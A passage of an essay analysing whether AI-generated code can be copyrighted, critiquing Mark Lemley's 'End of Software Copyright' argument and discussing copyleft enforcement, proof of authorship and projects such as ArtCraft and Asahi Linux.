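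4. She has to show that the company took lines that she wrote, or a structure that she designed. The presumption doesn't help with material she disclaimed.

Step 3 is harder for the company if the project has no records, because generated and handwritten code look alike. But the company can demand her prompt logs during the lawsuit. If she has none, both sides have to argue from the code itself. The whole industry has the same problem, according to the abstract of *Code Without Copyright*, by Sonali Maitra of Stanford Law School, in Legal Theory Blog's *Maitra on Code Without Copyright* (2026). A dominant share of new code has no author, according to the abstract, and "it's very hard to tell which lines those are".

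Copyleft claims failed for lack of this kind of proof even before AI wrote code. Christoph Hellwig, a kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg for breaking the GPL. In 2016 the court dismissed his claim because he had not shown precisely enough which code was his and where VMware's product used it. The kernel has thousands of contributors, each of whom can usually sue only over their own work, and generated code adds lines that belong to none of them.

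### Lemley's argument that no AI-generated code has copyright

In *The End of Software Copyright*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues that AI-generated code is "uncopyrightable regardless of how it is made". His abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026), considers three cases, in which the tool copied proprietary code, copied open-source code, or wrote something new. He thinks the user gets no copyright in any of these cases.

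**Copied proprietary code.** Lemley writes that if part of a program infringes, the law denies the user protection even for original parts that are "intermingled" with it. This rule comes from Section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, which withholds protection from "any part of the work" that uses existing material unlawfully. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer had used the *Rocky* characters without permission in an outline for a sequel. The court held that he had no copyright in any of the outline because the characters ran through all of it.

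But the words "any part" also limit the rule. The committee report on the Act explained that an unauthorised translation of a novel would get no protection, whereas the owner of a poetry anthology could still sue over the anthology if one poem was unauthorised. Most programs with a copied function are closer to the anthology. If 40 lines of the backup patch match another company's retry module, the developer's separate code for ordering uploads doesn't use that module and should keep its copyright. Lemley's argument is stronger when the copied code shapes everything around it, as a copied architecture might.

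It also applies only when the tool has copied something. The best models rarely copied code in the tests by Xu, Gao and colleagues, and according to Fenwick, the Ninth Circuit treated Copilot's output as new code.

Lemley argues that most open-source licences are "viral", so a user who includes such code "even unwittingly, has agreed" to let others copy the user's own code. This is the least convincing part of the abstract, because many of the most widely used licences, including MIT and Apache, are permissive and make no such demand. A user who unknowingly includes MIT code may only have to reproduce its copyright and licence notice.

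It is doubtful that the user has agreed to a copyleft licence. Under the GPL, people accept the licence by distributing the program, because nothing else allows them to distribute it. That is a fair inference about a company that downloads a GPL program and ships it, but a strange one about a developer who has never heard of the program and doesn't know that a model reproduced 30 lines of it. Without agreement, the developer has distributed somebody's code without permission, which is infringement. The owner can ask for damages and an order to stop. The developer can then remove the 30 lines, or keep them and comply with the licence. A court would not normally order the developer to publish the rest of their program.

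Even if the licence did bind the developer, it would not make the code uncopyrightable. Torvalds and other Linux kernel developers have let everyone copy their work under the GPL for decades, and they still own the copyright. At most, Lemley has shown that a user might have to license a copyright, which assumes that the user has one.

Lemley's argument depends almost entirely on his remaining category, new code, since most output copies nothing. He simply states that such "AI-generated code is uncopyrightable". That is the US Copyright Office's position, and probably US law, for the unchanged answer to a short prompt. It does not cover the parts that a developer wrote, dictated or arranged, and it does not describe current British law.

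Whether Lemley is right therefore depends on what counts as AI-generated code. If the term covers only lines whose expression came from a tool, his conclusion about new code is hard to dispute in the United States, but everything else can still be copyrighted. He seems to want a broader result, because he concludes that the end of software copyright "may be here already". He cites surveys in which nearly 90 percent of programmers use AI tools, but that figure measures the share of programmers, not the share of code, and it includes a programmer who asks Claude to find a bug and then fixes it by hand.

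### How settled the question is

Guadamuz doubts the matter is closed, partly because the usual examples are American and because so much code is now involved. One report he cites estimates that AI writes about half of new code, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI put the share there at about 80 percent. Guadamuz writes that if none of this code has copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries "is now in the public domain".

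The scale of the problem is a reason for legislators to act, but it is a weaker argument about what the law is now. American judges who read "author" to mean a human being would not change their minds because software companies could lose money. His point about geography is stronger. A company that sells the same program in London, Beijing and New York can't conclude from *Thaler* that the program has no copyright anywhere.

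Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies with closed source code are protecting it by recording what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets. An open-source project can keep the same records, but it can't treat published code as a secret. A speaker on *Panel 5* (2026), at an April discussion of copyright in software, said that without copyright, governing open source would become much less reliable and the industry might turn to secrecy and perhaps patents. Maitra, by contrast, argues that open source would survive and even benefit if Congress removed programs from copyright altogether, and proposes that it do so with a temporary wind-down for existing rights.

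Maitra is probably right about projects like chardet, which require nothing of their users. Copyleft projects would lose their only way to make companies share their changes. Copyright would no longer stop them from copying closed programs, but that is of little use when the source code is secret.

AI can also be used to replace proprietary software with open-source programs. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of open-source programs that the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5 to replace seven of Adobe's creative applications. According to the project, the programs are based on public specifications and observations of how Adobe's software behaves. If so, Thomas had less exposure to Adobe's code than Blanchard had to chardet's. But it is unclear how much of ArtCraft Claude wrote, and therefore how much of it Thomas can license.

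Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer Macs, had the opposite experience. It had published most of its own code under the MIT licence so that other operating systems could reuse it. In November 2026 it announced it was moving all its repositories to the GPL, after noticing what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) calls "LLM-assisted license laundering". The GPL will let Asahi demand more from anyone whose version still contains its developers' expression, but neither licence restricts a rewrite that contains none.
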